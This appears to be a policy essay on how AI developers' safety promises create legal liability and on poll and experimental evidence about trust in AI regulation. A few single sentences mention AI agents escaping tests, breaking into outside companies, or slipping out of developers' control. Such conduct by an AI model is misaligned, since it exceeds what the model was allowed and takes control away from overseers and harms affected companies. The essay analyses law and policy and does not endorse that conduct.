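Even when a promise includes a number, it can be hard to tell whether a company broke it. Florida alleges that OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to research on controlling advanced AI but provided only 1 or 2 percent. In its public announcement in July 2023, OpenAI pledged only 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Suppose that came to 20 units out of 100, or 5 a year. If the company used 300 units the next year, 5 units would be 1.7 percent of the total, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while providing the share that Florida complains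 about. However, it disbanded the research team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period. Florida includes the pledge in its account of the facts but doesn't name it in its list of deceptive statements.

Materiality is probably the weakest part of a deception case about catastrophic risk. Someone who buys a chatbot subscription to draft emails may not care whether the company protects its model weights from foreign spies. The FTC's policy statement presumes that express claims are material, though a company can try to rebut that. The case would be easier to make if the company had used its safety record to win customers, as firms selling to banks and hospitals often do.

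Federal penalties for a first offence are also limited. The FTC generally obtains an order against the company and can seek civil penalties only if the company later breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The agency chooses which cases to bring, and its priorities change with the administration. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr, saying the order unduly burdened innovation.

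### Promises to investors

Companies tell investors that they value safety, integrity and the law, and courts usually excuse these statements as "puffery", praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which its chief executive had broken, because the code set out aspirations and didn't promise that everyone would meet them. In 2019 another appeals court ruled similarly on the health insurer Cigna's general statements that it was committed to obeying the rules.

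The Massey Energy litigation shows when safety claims stop being puffery. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had repeatedly told investors that it put safety first and had published an accident rate better than the industry average. Shareholders alleged that the rate was false and that the company had routinely put coal production ahead of safety.

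Massey asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that its safety statements were too general to matter. Judge Irene Berger refused in March 2012, reasoning that the company had made safety a recurring theme and backed it with figures, so investors could plausibly have thought the statements important. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey in 2011, agreed to pay $265 million, and the court approved the settlement in 2014. The settlement was 265 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But no court found that Massey had defrauded its investors, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true, and the case settled before trial.

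A later criminal case suggests that softer wording might help a defendant. After the explosion, Massey told shareholders that "we strive to be in compliance with all regulations at all times". Prosecutors charged Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, with fraud over that statement and with conspiring to break mine safety rules. In 2015 a jury convicted him of the conspiracy and acquitted him of the charges over the statement. The word "strive" may have helped him, but juries don't give reasons, and prosecutors also had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

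Investors' claims can be very large because many people trade the same shares. Suppose a false safety claim keeps a share price $5 too high, and the price drops by $5 when the truth comes out. If investors bought 50 million shares at the inflated price and still held them when it dropped, they lost $250 million. When shares trade in an efficient public market, courts presume that buyers relied on the price, and so indirectly on the statement. Investors in a privately held developer don't have this presumption and must show that they themselves relied on the statement.

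Warnings can also mislead. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that users' data might be misused when it already had been. An AI developer would face the same argument if it warned investors that its agents could escape a test when it knew that some already had.

Early securities cases over AI have concerned what products can do rather than whether they are safe. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle federal charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In June 2025 shareholders sued Apple, alleging that it had misled them about how soon an improved, AI-based version of Siri would be ready. Investors could bring similar claims about safety if a developer published a specific false statement, such as a figure for how often its safeguards stop attacks. They would still need evidence that executives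 knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the signs, and that the share price fell because the truth came out.

### Safety plans as evidence of negligence

A person injured by an AI system must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but doesn't need to show that it said anything false. A published safety framework can help them do this. If the framework describes a safeguard that the company then left out, the description is evidence that the precaution was practical. The company will also find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a danger the framework names.

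Florida uses Altman's words in this second way. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI's leaders knew, by their own account, that ChatGPT could cause harm up to and including human extinction, and released it anyway. Private claimants are also suing. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes a suit in which the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose accuse OpenAI of negligence in developing and marketing ChatGPT.

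A company's own rules do not set the legal standard, however. In Indiana, a shopper sued Walmart after slipping on a puddle. The trial judge told jurors that they could treat the company's store manual as evidence of what Walmart considered ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2002, because the legal test is what a reasonable company would do, not what Walmart believed it should do. The court also did not want to discourage companies from setting high standards for themselves.

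A court can find a company careless even if the company followed standard industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still found the tugs unfit for the voyage, reasoning that an entire industry can lag behind what is prudent. If every leading AI developer dropped the same safeguard, a jury could still decide that a careful company would have kept it.

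A claimant might also argue that a company took on a legal duty by making its promise. Under a long-standing rule, someone who undertakes to protect others must do so with reasonable care if those people rely on the protection or if a careless attempt would increase their danger. Florida says that OpenAI "voluntarily" assumed its duties by choosing to sell ChatGPT in the state, not by publishing a particular pledge. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack would find it difficult to enforce a pledge under this rule, since it may never have heard of the pledge, let alone relied on it.

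Obeying a statute is usually not a complete defence to negligence, because statutes often set a minimum and a reasonable company may need to do more. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a musician who had lost her arm after an injection, even though federal regulators had approved the drug's warning label. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) says that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies, which removes most doubt about whether complying with it is a complete defence. A developer can tell a jury that it complied, which may help, but the jury can still find the developer negligent. This would change if Congress passed a law that overrode state negligence claims.

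Breaking a statute can be strong evidence of fault. In California, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it violated a law, the violation caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim was among the people it was meant to protect. A driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian easily meets these conditions, but it is much less clear whether a developer that breaches SB 53 would.

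Suppose a developer fails to publish a report on a new model, and a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital. The missing report didn't cause the attack. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), when it held that a chiropractor's lack of the required licence did not prove that his treatment was careless.

Courts have also disagreed about whether people can sue a company for failing to report problems to the government. In 2013 a federal appeals court let an Arizona patient sue Medtronic for not telling regulators about problems with an implanted pump, because the warning might have reached his doctors. In 2018 the Arizona Supreme Court rejected that reading of state law, partly because the regulators had no duty to pass such reports on. SB 53's incident reports are confidential, and the state decides whether to share them with other officials. A claimant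 would therefore struggle to show that a missing report would have protected her.

SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks is a better basis for the presumption, because it covers what a company does as well as what it publishes. But courts defer to safety statutes partly because a legislature chose the standard, and here the company chose it. If breaking a framework automatically proved carelessness, the developer with the most ambitious plan would be the easiest to sue. It would be fairer to let jurors consider the breach as evidence, as they would if a store broke the rules in its own manual.

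New European product-liability legislation, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Under it, courts must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the harm the claimant suffered. Courts have not yet decided whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as such requirements.

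### Who can sue, and proposals to change that

Only California's Attorney General can recover penalties under SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act also gives injured people no right to sue. The main exception in California is that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

Private claimants may also be able to enforce SB 53 through California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" practices. The California Supreme Court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that private claimants can sometimes use this ban to enforce a law that gives them no right to sue. They would have to have lost money or property, and could win only an injunction or the return of money, not damages or penalties. The argument for private claims is reasonable because SB 53 reserves only its penalties to the Attorney General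 and preserves other remedies, though developers would reply that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to that office.

People who believe a company has broken a promise must also sue in time. Elon Musk accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to remain a non-profit and sought more than $130 billion. According to Faegre Drinker, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims without deciding whether anyone had misled him.

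California considered much wider liability before it passed SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek damages, including punitive damages, as well as penalties when a model caused death, injury or property damage. SB 53 has no such provision. Its penalties for a developer that breaks its framework depend on the severity of the violation, but the maximum is the same regardless of how many people, if any, are hurt or killed. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the law as weakened by industry lobbying.

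Some proposals in 2026 would limit AI developers' liability, while others would expand it. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for the most serious harms if they had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It had not become law when the state enacted its audit requirement in July. In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the news site Transformer. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

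A liability shield like the one in Illinois would serve the public poorly if developers could write whatever plan they liked. A company could publish a modest plan, follow it, and leave injured people to bear losses that reasonable care would have prevented. Liability for every unintended action, however, would give companies a strong reason to take even precautions that no statute mentions. But it could also make them pay for harm that no reasonable precaution would have stopped, and a small developer might be unable to pay at all.

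### One sentence in three forms

In a hypothetical case, a large, publicly traded developer writes, "Outside experts test every model's hacking ability before we release it," but then releases a model that no outsider has tested. A criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers a serious injury. The company's share price falls when a newspaper reveals that no outside test took place.

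The wording and location of the sentence affect each claim differently. The company could have made a firm promise in a blog post, written "We aim to have outside experts test" instead, or put the firm promise in the framework that SB 53 requires.

| Claim | Firm promise in a blog post | Aim in a blog post | Firm promise in the legal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Strong if the testing mattered to customers | Weak, unless the company had no real plan to arrange tests | As strong as for the blog post |
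| Securities fraud | Strong if executives knew about the missing test | Weak for the same reason as Massey's "strive" | Similar to the blog post, though the company may argue that it wrote the document for regulators |
| Negligence | Evidence that the company knew of the danger and thought testing practical | Nearly the same evidence | The same evidence, plus an argument that the breach creates a presumption of fault |
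| SB 53 | Possible penalty for a false statement about managing catastrophic risk | Little chance of a penalty | Penalty for failing to follow the framework, and perhaps for a false statement |

Softer wording, such as "aim to test" instead of "test", reduces the risk of a suit over the promise itself, which helps the company most against customers, investors and the state. It does little against a suit by the patient over the missing test, because her case depends mainly on what the company knew and did.

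The patient must still prove that the missing test caused her injury, which may be harder than proving carelessness. Courts generally require her to show that the test would more likely than not have prevented it. If outside experts would have found and fixed the problem in only 30 percent of such cases, she would probably lose, whichever wording the company had used. The developer could also blame the hospital's security failures and the criminal's choices. A deception claim avoids this difficulty because the Attorney General doesn't have to show that the broken promise injured anyone.

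The law also treats statements about the past differently from promises. If the company's release report said that outsiders had tested this model, the statement would be false, and the company could not excuse it by saying its plans had changed. SB 53 requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators took part in each assessment, so a developer that quietly drops a promise will still have to describe its practice at every release.

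### The cost to candour

Under the model of promising less, companies will use vaguer wording if specific wording exposes them to penalties, and these older laws strengthen that incentive. The laws can also discourage companies from discussing danger. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that Florida's request for an injunction cites OpenAI's public support for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." An executive who reads that may decide to say less about risk.

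Silence is often the safest choice under securities law. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors cannot bring the usual kind of fraud claim over a company's silence on a subject unless that silence made one of its other statements misleading. A company therefore takes less risk by publishing no figure for its safeguards than by publishing a wrong one.

But the danger to candour is limited. These laws don't punish a company that keeps an ambitious promise, or one that openly changes a promise before acting against it. Under the ordinary rules of evidence, if a developer strengthens its safeguards after an accident, a claimant generally can't use the change to prove that the earlier safeguards were careless. And a company that makes every promise vague loses some of the commercial benefit of making them, since banks and hospitals can ask for specific assurances in their contracts.

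There are three main ways to protect candour, and each has a price.

A law could require every developer to answer the same specific questions, such as whether outsiders tested a model, for how long and with what access. Lawyers then couldn't advise their clients to leave the answers vague. The law wouldn't have to say how much testing is enough, which would reduce the risk of setting the wrong standard. But the questions would still go out of date, companies would have to reveal some information that helps attackers or rivals, and a developer could comply by truthfully answering "no" to all of them.

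SB 53 gives AI developers who report safety incidents much less protection than pilots get. Pilots can report safety problems to a programme that NASA runs, and federal aviation officials generally won't use the reports to punish unintentional violations. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it doesn't stop the Attorney General from using them or a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. Stronger protection would probably produce fuller reports, but it could also keep important evidence from injured people. A sensible version would protect the report while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation.

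**Safe harbours** protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Since 1995 federal law has protected many corporate forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, and companies have responded with long lists of standard warnings that few investors read. SB 53 already excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California can also let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by meeting equivalent or stricter federal ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*.

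The good-faith exception has the smallest downside of these protections, because it covers honest mistakes in what a company says without excusing careless conduct. A broader safe harbour should require evidence of good practice, not just a published plan. An independent audit could provide that evidence only if the auditor judged whether the company's precautions were adequate, which the Illinois audits mostly won't do.

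## Surveys and experiments on trust

California's legislature said in SB 53 that greater transparency could increase public trust. Polls from 2025 and 2026 show that most Americans want more regulation of AI and that few trust the companies that would be regulated. The polls don't show that a law would raise trust. Experiments suggest that a law's effect on trust depends on what people think it has made companies do.

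### Trust in companies and in government

In February 2026, Pew asked American adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" and in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). Of the 5,119 respondents, 59 percent distrusted companies and 67 percent distrusted the government (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Fox News found that 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, almost unchanged since 2023.

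In May 2025, 31 percent of 3,007 adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, including only 3 percent who chose "a lot", according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust, the share of people who trust an organisation to use AI responsibly minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14 and large technology companies −18, and the federal government scored lower than AI companies.

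The polls show a general scepticism that probably extends to frontier developers, but they don't measure trust in the safety conduct that SB 53 covers. Someone who distrusts businesses that use AI may be thinking of a bank that uses a chatbot to turn down loans, and may have no opinion on whether OpenAI tests its models for the ability to help make biological weapons.

People support AI rules much more than they trust anyone who would make or follow them. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found in October 2026 that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74 percent), Republicans (61 percent) and independents (56 percent) wanted more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)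 reports that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a priority for the government. But 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more.

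It is less clear that people prefer binding rules to self-regulation. The largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran it with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Respondents said whether they agreed that each of five bodies or arrangements should regulate AI.

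| Who should regulate AI | Agree |
|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76 percent |
| Industry, government and existing regulators together | 71 percent |
| The government or existing regulators | 69 percent |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65 percent |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64 percent |

Respondents could agree with as many options as they liked, and most seem to have agreed with nearly all of them. Industry regulation drew about as much support as a dedicated regulator. In the United States, Gallup similarly found majorities in favour of government regulation, rules that companies agree among themselves, and testing by independent experts. A legislator can cite these results as support for regulation, but not as a rejection of voluntary commitments. A poll would have to make people choose between the two to show which they prefer.

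### Why wanting rules is different from trusting companies

People may want regulation because they distrust companies, and they may still distrust those companies once the regulation is in place.

The country figures from Gillespie and colleagues fit this explanation. Finland had the lowest trust in AI systems, at 3.2 on a scale of 1 to 7, and the highest share of people who thought regulation was necessary, at 86 percent. India had nearly the highest trust, at 5.2, and was the only country where fewer than half (48 percent) thought regulation was necessary. One would expect the reverse if support for regulation rose with trust, though these are two extreme cases out of 47 countries and they differ in many other ways.

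Many people also doubt that the government can regulate AI well. If Navigator's 66 percent and Pew's 67 percent both hold for the country as a whole, at least a third of Americans want more regulation but distrust the government to carry it out. A law enforced by the government may do little to reassure them. Navigator's respondents trusted independent experts most to regulate AI, ahead of both government and the industry.

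The study's strongest evidence that law builds trust is that 84 percent of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws, regulations or policies governed responsible use. However, almost every safeguard listed got a similar response, including staff training (84 percent), monitoring for accuracy (84 percent) and a right to keep one's data out of the system (86 percent). Assurance by an independent third party came last of the eight at 74 percent. Respondents were predicting their own reaction to a law they had only imagined, and it is easy to say that a safeguard would be reassuring.

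Gillespie and colleagues also found that people who considered current rules adequate were much more likely to trust AI. The correlation was 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. In their statistical model, a factor combining belief that safeguards are adequate with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI predicted trust far better than did the benefits people expected, their knowledge of AI or their worry about its risks.

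One reason not to conclude that better laws would raise trust is that the measures overlap. One of the four questions on the adequacy of the rules is whether there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, which is very close to asking about trust. The model's factor also includes confidence in technology companies to act in the public interest, which is likely to predict trust in what they make.

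Trust in AI may also lead people to think the rules are adequate, rather than the other way round. Only 17 percent of respondents knew of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, yet 43 percent thought the rules were adequate. So at least about a quarter of respondents judged the rules adequate without knowing of any. Some of them probably already trusted AI and assumed that someone was overseeing it.

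Third, another factor, such as income, may influence both trust in AI and the belief that the rules are adequate. High earners were much more likely than low earners to trust AI, and more likely to call the rules adequate (69 percent against 28). Gillespie and colleagues warn that their data can't establish causes.

### Polls from before and after a law

A better test is to ask the same questions before and after a law enters into force, in places with and without it. The Melbourne researchers surveyed people in 17 countries about AI in late 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and again in late 2024, a few months after it entered into force. Five of the countries (Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands) are in the EU. Eight others (Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) are a reasonable comparison group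 because they are also advanced economies. The averages below give each country equal weight.

| | Willingness to rely on AI, 2022 and 2024 | Belief that the rules are adequate, 2022 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Five EU countries | 3.9, then 3.6 | 3.8, then 3.7 |
| Eight other advanced economies | 4.1, then 3.8 | 3.8, then 3.7 |

Both scales run from 1 to 7. Willingness to rely on AI fell by the same amount in both groups, and people's opinion of the rules hardly changed. Using all 47 countries in the later survey, Gillespie and colleagues likewise found that people under the AI Act were no more likely than those in other advanced economies to know of AI rules or to think them adequate.

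This is evidence that passing a major law doesn't by itself raise trust. It shows little about whether living under one does, because the act's first obligations began on 2 February 2025, just after the survey closed, and the duties for general-purpose models began six months later. The questions were also about trust in AI systems, not in the companies that develop them. A third survey in the same countries would be much more informative.

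Three US poll series include polls from before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The 2026 figure for trust in businesses comes from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The transparency figures are Quinnipiac's, as reported in AI Directory's *Quinnipiac poll more Americans use AI, few trust it* (2026).

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31 percent, May 2025 | 27 percent, 2026 |
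| Businesses aren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI | 76 percent, April 2025 | 76 percent, March 2026 |
| Want more regulation of AI | 60 percent, December 2025 | 66 percent, October 2026 |

The polls give no sign that SB 53 reassured people. It is mainly a transparency law, and complaints about transparency did not change. But the polls don't show that the law failed either. They cover the whole country, most of which has no such law, and opinion of AI was also getting worse for other reasons. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year. Navigator's second poll came after that summer's news of AI agents breaking into outside companies, which would make many people want more regulation regardless of what California had done.

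Politics further complicates the comparison. Pew found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. People probably answer such questions partly according to who is president, so confidence in regulation could change by several points after an election even if the rules stay the same.

The effect of a law may also be too small for an ordinary poll to detect. In late 2024, fewer than 17 percent of Americans knew of any law or policy on AI. Suppose 15 percent of Americans learn about a new safety law and become 10 percentage points more likely to trust developers as a result. Overall trust would then rise by 1.5 points. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, and the margin for a change between two such polls is about 4 points.

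New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, which gives pollsters another chance to test whether such laws affect public trust. A good study would survey several thousand people in those two states and in similar states without a law, in December 2026 and again a year later, and ask whether they had heard of the law. It could show whether people trust companies more when they know that a law protects them, but not whether the published safety frameworks themselves reassure anyone, because a company that publishes a framework for New York publishes it for everyone.

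### What experiments have found

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers decide at random who faces a rule. The most cited work on binding agreements, *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (Malhotra and Murnighan, 2002), compared binding and non-binding contracts. People whose partners cooperated under a binding contract tended to credit the contract. When the contract was non-binding, they were more likely to credit the partner, and so had more reason to trust that person later.

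Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* explains the finding with an example of two competing companies that agree not to use a cheap manufacturing process that harms the environment. If a binding contract rules out the process, each company learns little about the other from its compliance. Each would learn more if the other were free to use the process but chose not to.

By the same logic, a developer that published its test results voluntarily in 2024 revealed something about its character, while one that publishes them in 2026 may only show that it obeys the law. If this is right, replacing voluntary commitments with binding obligations could hurt companies' reputations even as it improves their conduct.

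The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a person who thinks a developer tests its models only to avoid a state fine can still reasonably expect the tests to happen. The reason for the good behaviour starts to matter where the law does not apply. If Congress overrode the state laws, people who had credited the law for the testing would have no reason to expect it to continue. They also have no reason to expect restraint on subjects the state laws leave out, such as pausing development.

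Later research also qualifies the finding. Robbins (2016) describes one body of work in which constraints raise trust at first but undermine it in the long run. Robbins argues that the effect depends on how people explain good behaviour, and that constraints strongly increase trust when people attribute that behaviour to the situation. Most people probably already think technology companies respond to incentives, so a credible law might reassure them about a company more than it would about a friend. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, treats the relationship between contracts and trust among firms as an open debate.

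The original experiments also involved individuals who agreed to a contract with each other, whereas a statute applies to every large developer at once, including those that opposed it, and the public deals with a developer mostly through its products. A voluntary promise earns goodwill only while the company keeps it. Anthropic's critics lost trust in its commitments when version 3.0 dropped the pause pledge, and they might not have if the company had never made that pledge.

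*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use at work affects trust. Participants judged professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others, and consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't mention it. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who concealed their AI use and were exposed by someone else lost even more trust.

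These experiments do not show that safety disclosures lower trust. The people in them admitted to something that their audience regarded as not quite legitimate, like a student admitting to help with an essay. A developer that publishes its safety tests is describing precautions, which most people would count in its favour. The result is more relevant to bad news, such as when a company reports in a system card that its model can help with cyberattacks, or reports that it lost control of its agents. The company might then lose trust by being honest, but it would probably lose more if an investigator revealed the problem first.

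**Certification.** Two studies tested labels on AI systems, the closest experimental equivalent of an audit. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it at both low and high stakes, with a larger effect at high stakes.

*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system. Seals raised trust only among participants who trusted the institution that issued them. Although participants most wanted verification, they least understood the seals that certified a verified system.

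The two results are compatible if participants in the first study found the certifier credible. The second result matters more for law because it implies that an audit or a regulator's approval can increase trust in a company only to the extent that people trust the auditor or regulator. Two thirds of Americans distrust the government to regulate AI, and developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, so it isn't obvious that either government approval or these audits would increase trust. Both studies also used ordinary applications and a label that everyone could see, whereas few people will read the summary of an Illinois audit.

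### When trust depends on the regulator

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model to work out when trust in a regulator can last. In the model, users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to pay more to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay to enforce the rules. People in each group tend to copy whoever is doing best.

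In the paper's main numerical example, a user gains 4 from a safe system. A developer gains 4 from a sale, pays 0.5 to make its system safe, and loses 1.5 if a regulator catches it selling an unsafe one. The developer therefore does better by making its system safe whenever the regulator enforces the rules. The regulator spends 0.5 on enforcement and receives 4 in funding when people adopt AI.

If users can't tell whether a regulator is doing its job, it receives the same funding either way and saves 0.5 by doing nothing. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop paying for safety. If unsafe AI is merely less useful than safe AI, users adopt it anyway. If it does them more harm than good, they refuse to adopt any AI, including systems that would have benefited them. Harsher penalties for developers don't help, because regulators that have stopped enforcing never impose them.

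A government could pay regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. At first, regulators start enforcing and developers become safe. But with nobody left to catch, regulators relax and unsafe developers return. For some starting points, the model repeats this cycle indefinitely.

The paper's better solution is for users to adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record. A regulator that does nothing then loses its funding, because nobody adopts, while one that enforces the rules receives 4, spends 0.5 on enforcement and keeps 3.5. Enforcement, safety and trust can then all last. But if enforcement costs 5, a diligent regulator loses 1 and would do better to give up. Sceptical users then make things worse in one respect, because they turn down AI that would have been moderately useful even without proper regulation.

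Alalawi and colleagues think it is plausible that frontier AI is expensive to test, because testing takes a lot of computing power and specialist staff, and public bodies have to compete with developers for both. They recommend that governments build their own capacity to test models and tell the public which evaluators are reliable. The dispute over how California can verify compliance is largely about the same cost.

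Unlike the polls, the model captures an important connection between trust in companies and trust in regulators. It also suggests why a law like SB 53 might not raise trust even if officials enforced it well: incident reports are confidential, so the public has very little evidence for judging the regulator.

Other parts of the model are less convincing. A real agency doesn't lose its budget when people stop using chatbots, so it lacks the model's main incentive to do a good job unless voters or legislators supply it. The model also equates adopting AI with trusting it. Pew found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, although most don't trust AI companies or the government to manage AI responsibly. People use products they don't trust if the products are useful enough, so a developer can succeed commercially without being trusted. The paper acknowledges that users in its model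 can't choose between AI systems, and that the model doesn't fully capture the race between developers.

### What a published plan tells the public

A voluntary safety plan gives even an attentive public only partial evidence that a company is careful. Suppose 50 of 100 developers are careful and 50 are careless, and outsiders can't tell them apart directly. If 90 percent of the careful companies and 30 percent of the careless ones choose to publish a plan, then 45 careful and 15 careless companies publish. Someone who sees that a company has published can be 75 percent confident that it is careful (45 out of 60), compared with 50 percent before.

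If a law then makes every company publish, the public can no longer use publication to tell companies apart, as happened with charitable giving in India. Confidence falls back to 50 percent, even though no company has become less careful.

An audit can restore some of the difference in trust between careful and careless companies. Suppose 50 of 100 companies are careful, and all of them pass the audit, along with 40 percent of the careless ones. Then 50 of the 70 companies that pass are careful, so a pass justifies 71 percent confidence that a company is careful.

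| Rule | Confidence in a company that publishes or passes | Confidence in one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Publication is voluntary | 75 percent (45 of 60) | 12.5 percent (5 of 40) |
| Every company must publish | 50 percent (50 of 100) | No such companies |
| Every company must publish and have an audit | 71 percent (50 of 70) | 0 percent (0 of 30) |

The audit has to be demanding. If it mainly tests whether a company followed its own plan, as in Illinois, and 90 percent of careless companies pass, a pass justifies only 53 percent confidence that a company is careful.

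None of these rules changes average confidence in the companies, which stays at 50 percent. With voluntary publication, confidence is 75 percent for 60 companies and 12.5 percent for the other 40. With the audit, it is 71 percent for 70 companies and zero for the other 30. As long as people judge correctly, better information only shifts trust between companies, and a law has to make more companies careful to raise the average. If it raised the number of careful companies from 50 to 70, confidence in a company that merely published would be 70 percent, and a pass in the audit would justify 85 percent.

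The percentages are invented, and the example probably overstates what the public lost through SB 53, because most leading developers already published frameworks before it. The example also considers only whether a company publishes a framework. Readers who compare the frameworks can still learn a lot from them, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's. But most people will never read one, and the existence of a plan or the result of an audit may be all the information they get.

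### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that we should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. This means trusting people who deserve it and not trusting those who don't. To do so, people need evidence of whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill doubted that transparency alone provides this evidence, because a mass of published information can confuse people who can't check it.

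*Trust or Check?*, a game-theory paper from March 2026, defines trust as checking less often on what an AI system does. If users stop checking altogether, companies can profit by shifting more and more risk onto them, so some continued checking protects everyone. On that view, a law that persuaded people to stop checking entirely would do harm, even if it had made companies somewhat safer.

By O'Neill's standard, compulsory publication with an audit places trust better than voluntary publication does for the 100 imaginary developers, even though a pass in the audit justifies slightly less confidence than a voluntary plan. Under voluntary publication, public confidence averages 69 percent in the careful companies and 31 percent in the careless ones, a gap of 38 points. Under compulsory publication, the gap is zero without an audit and 43 points with one (71 percent against 29).

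Polls that ask about "businesses" or "companies" as a group can't measure this gap. The fall in Gallup's figure from 31 to 27 percent would be good news only if people had stopped trusting careless companies rather than careful ones. Pollsters could find out by asking about each developer separately and comparing the answers with what outside testers and auditors report about it.
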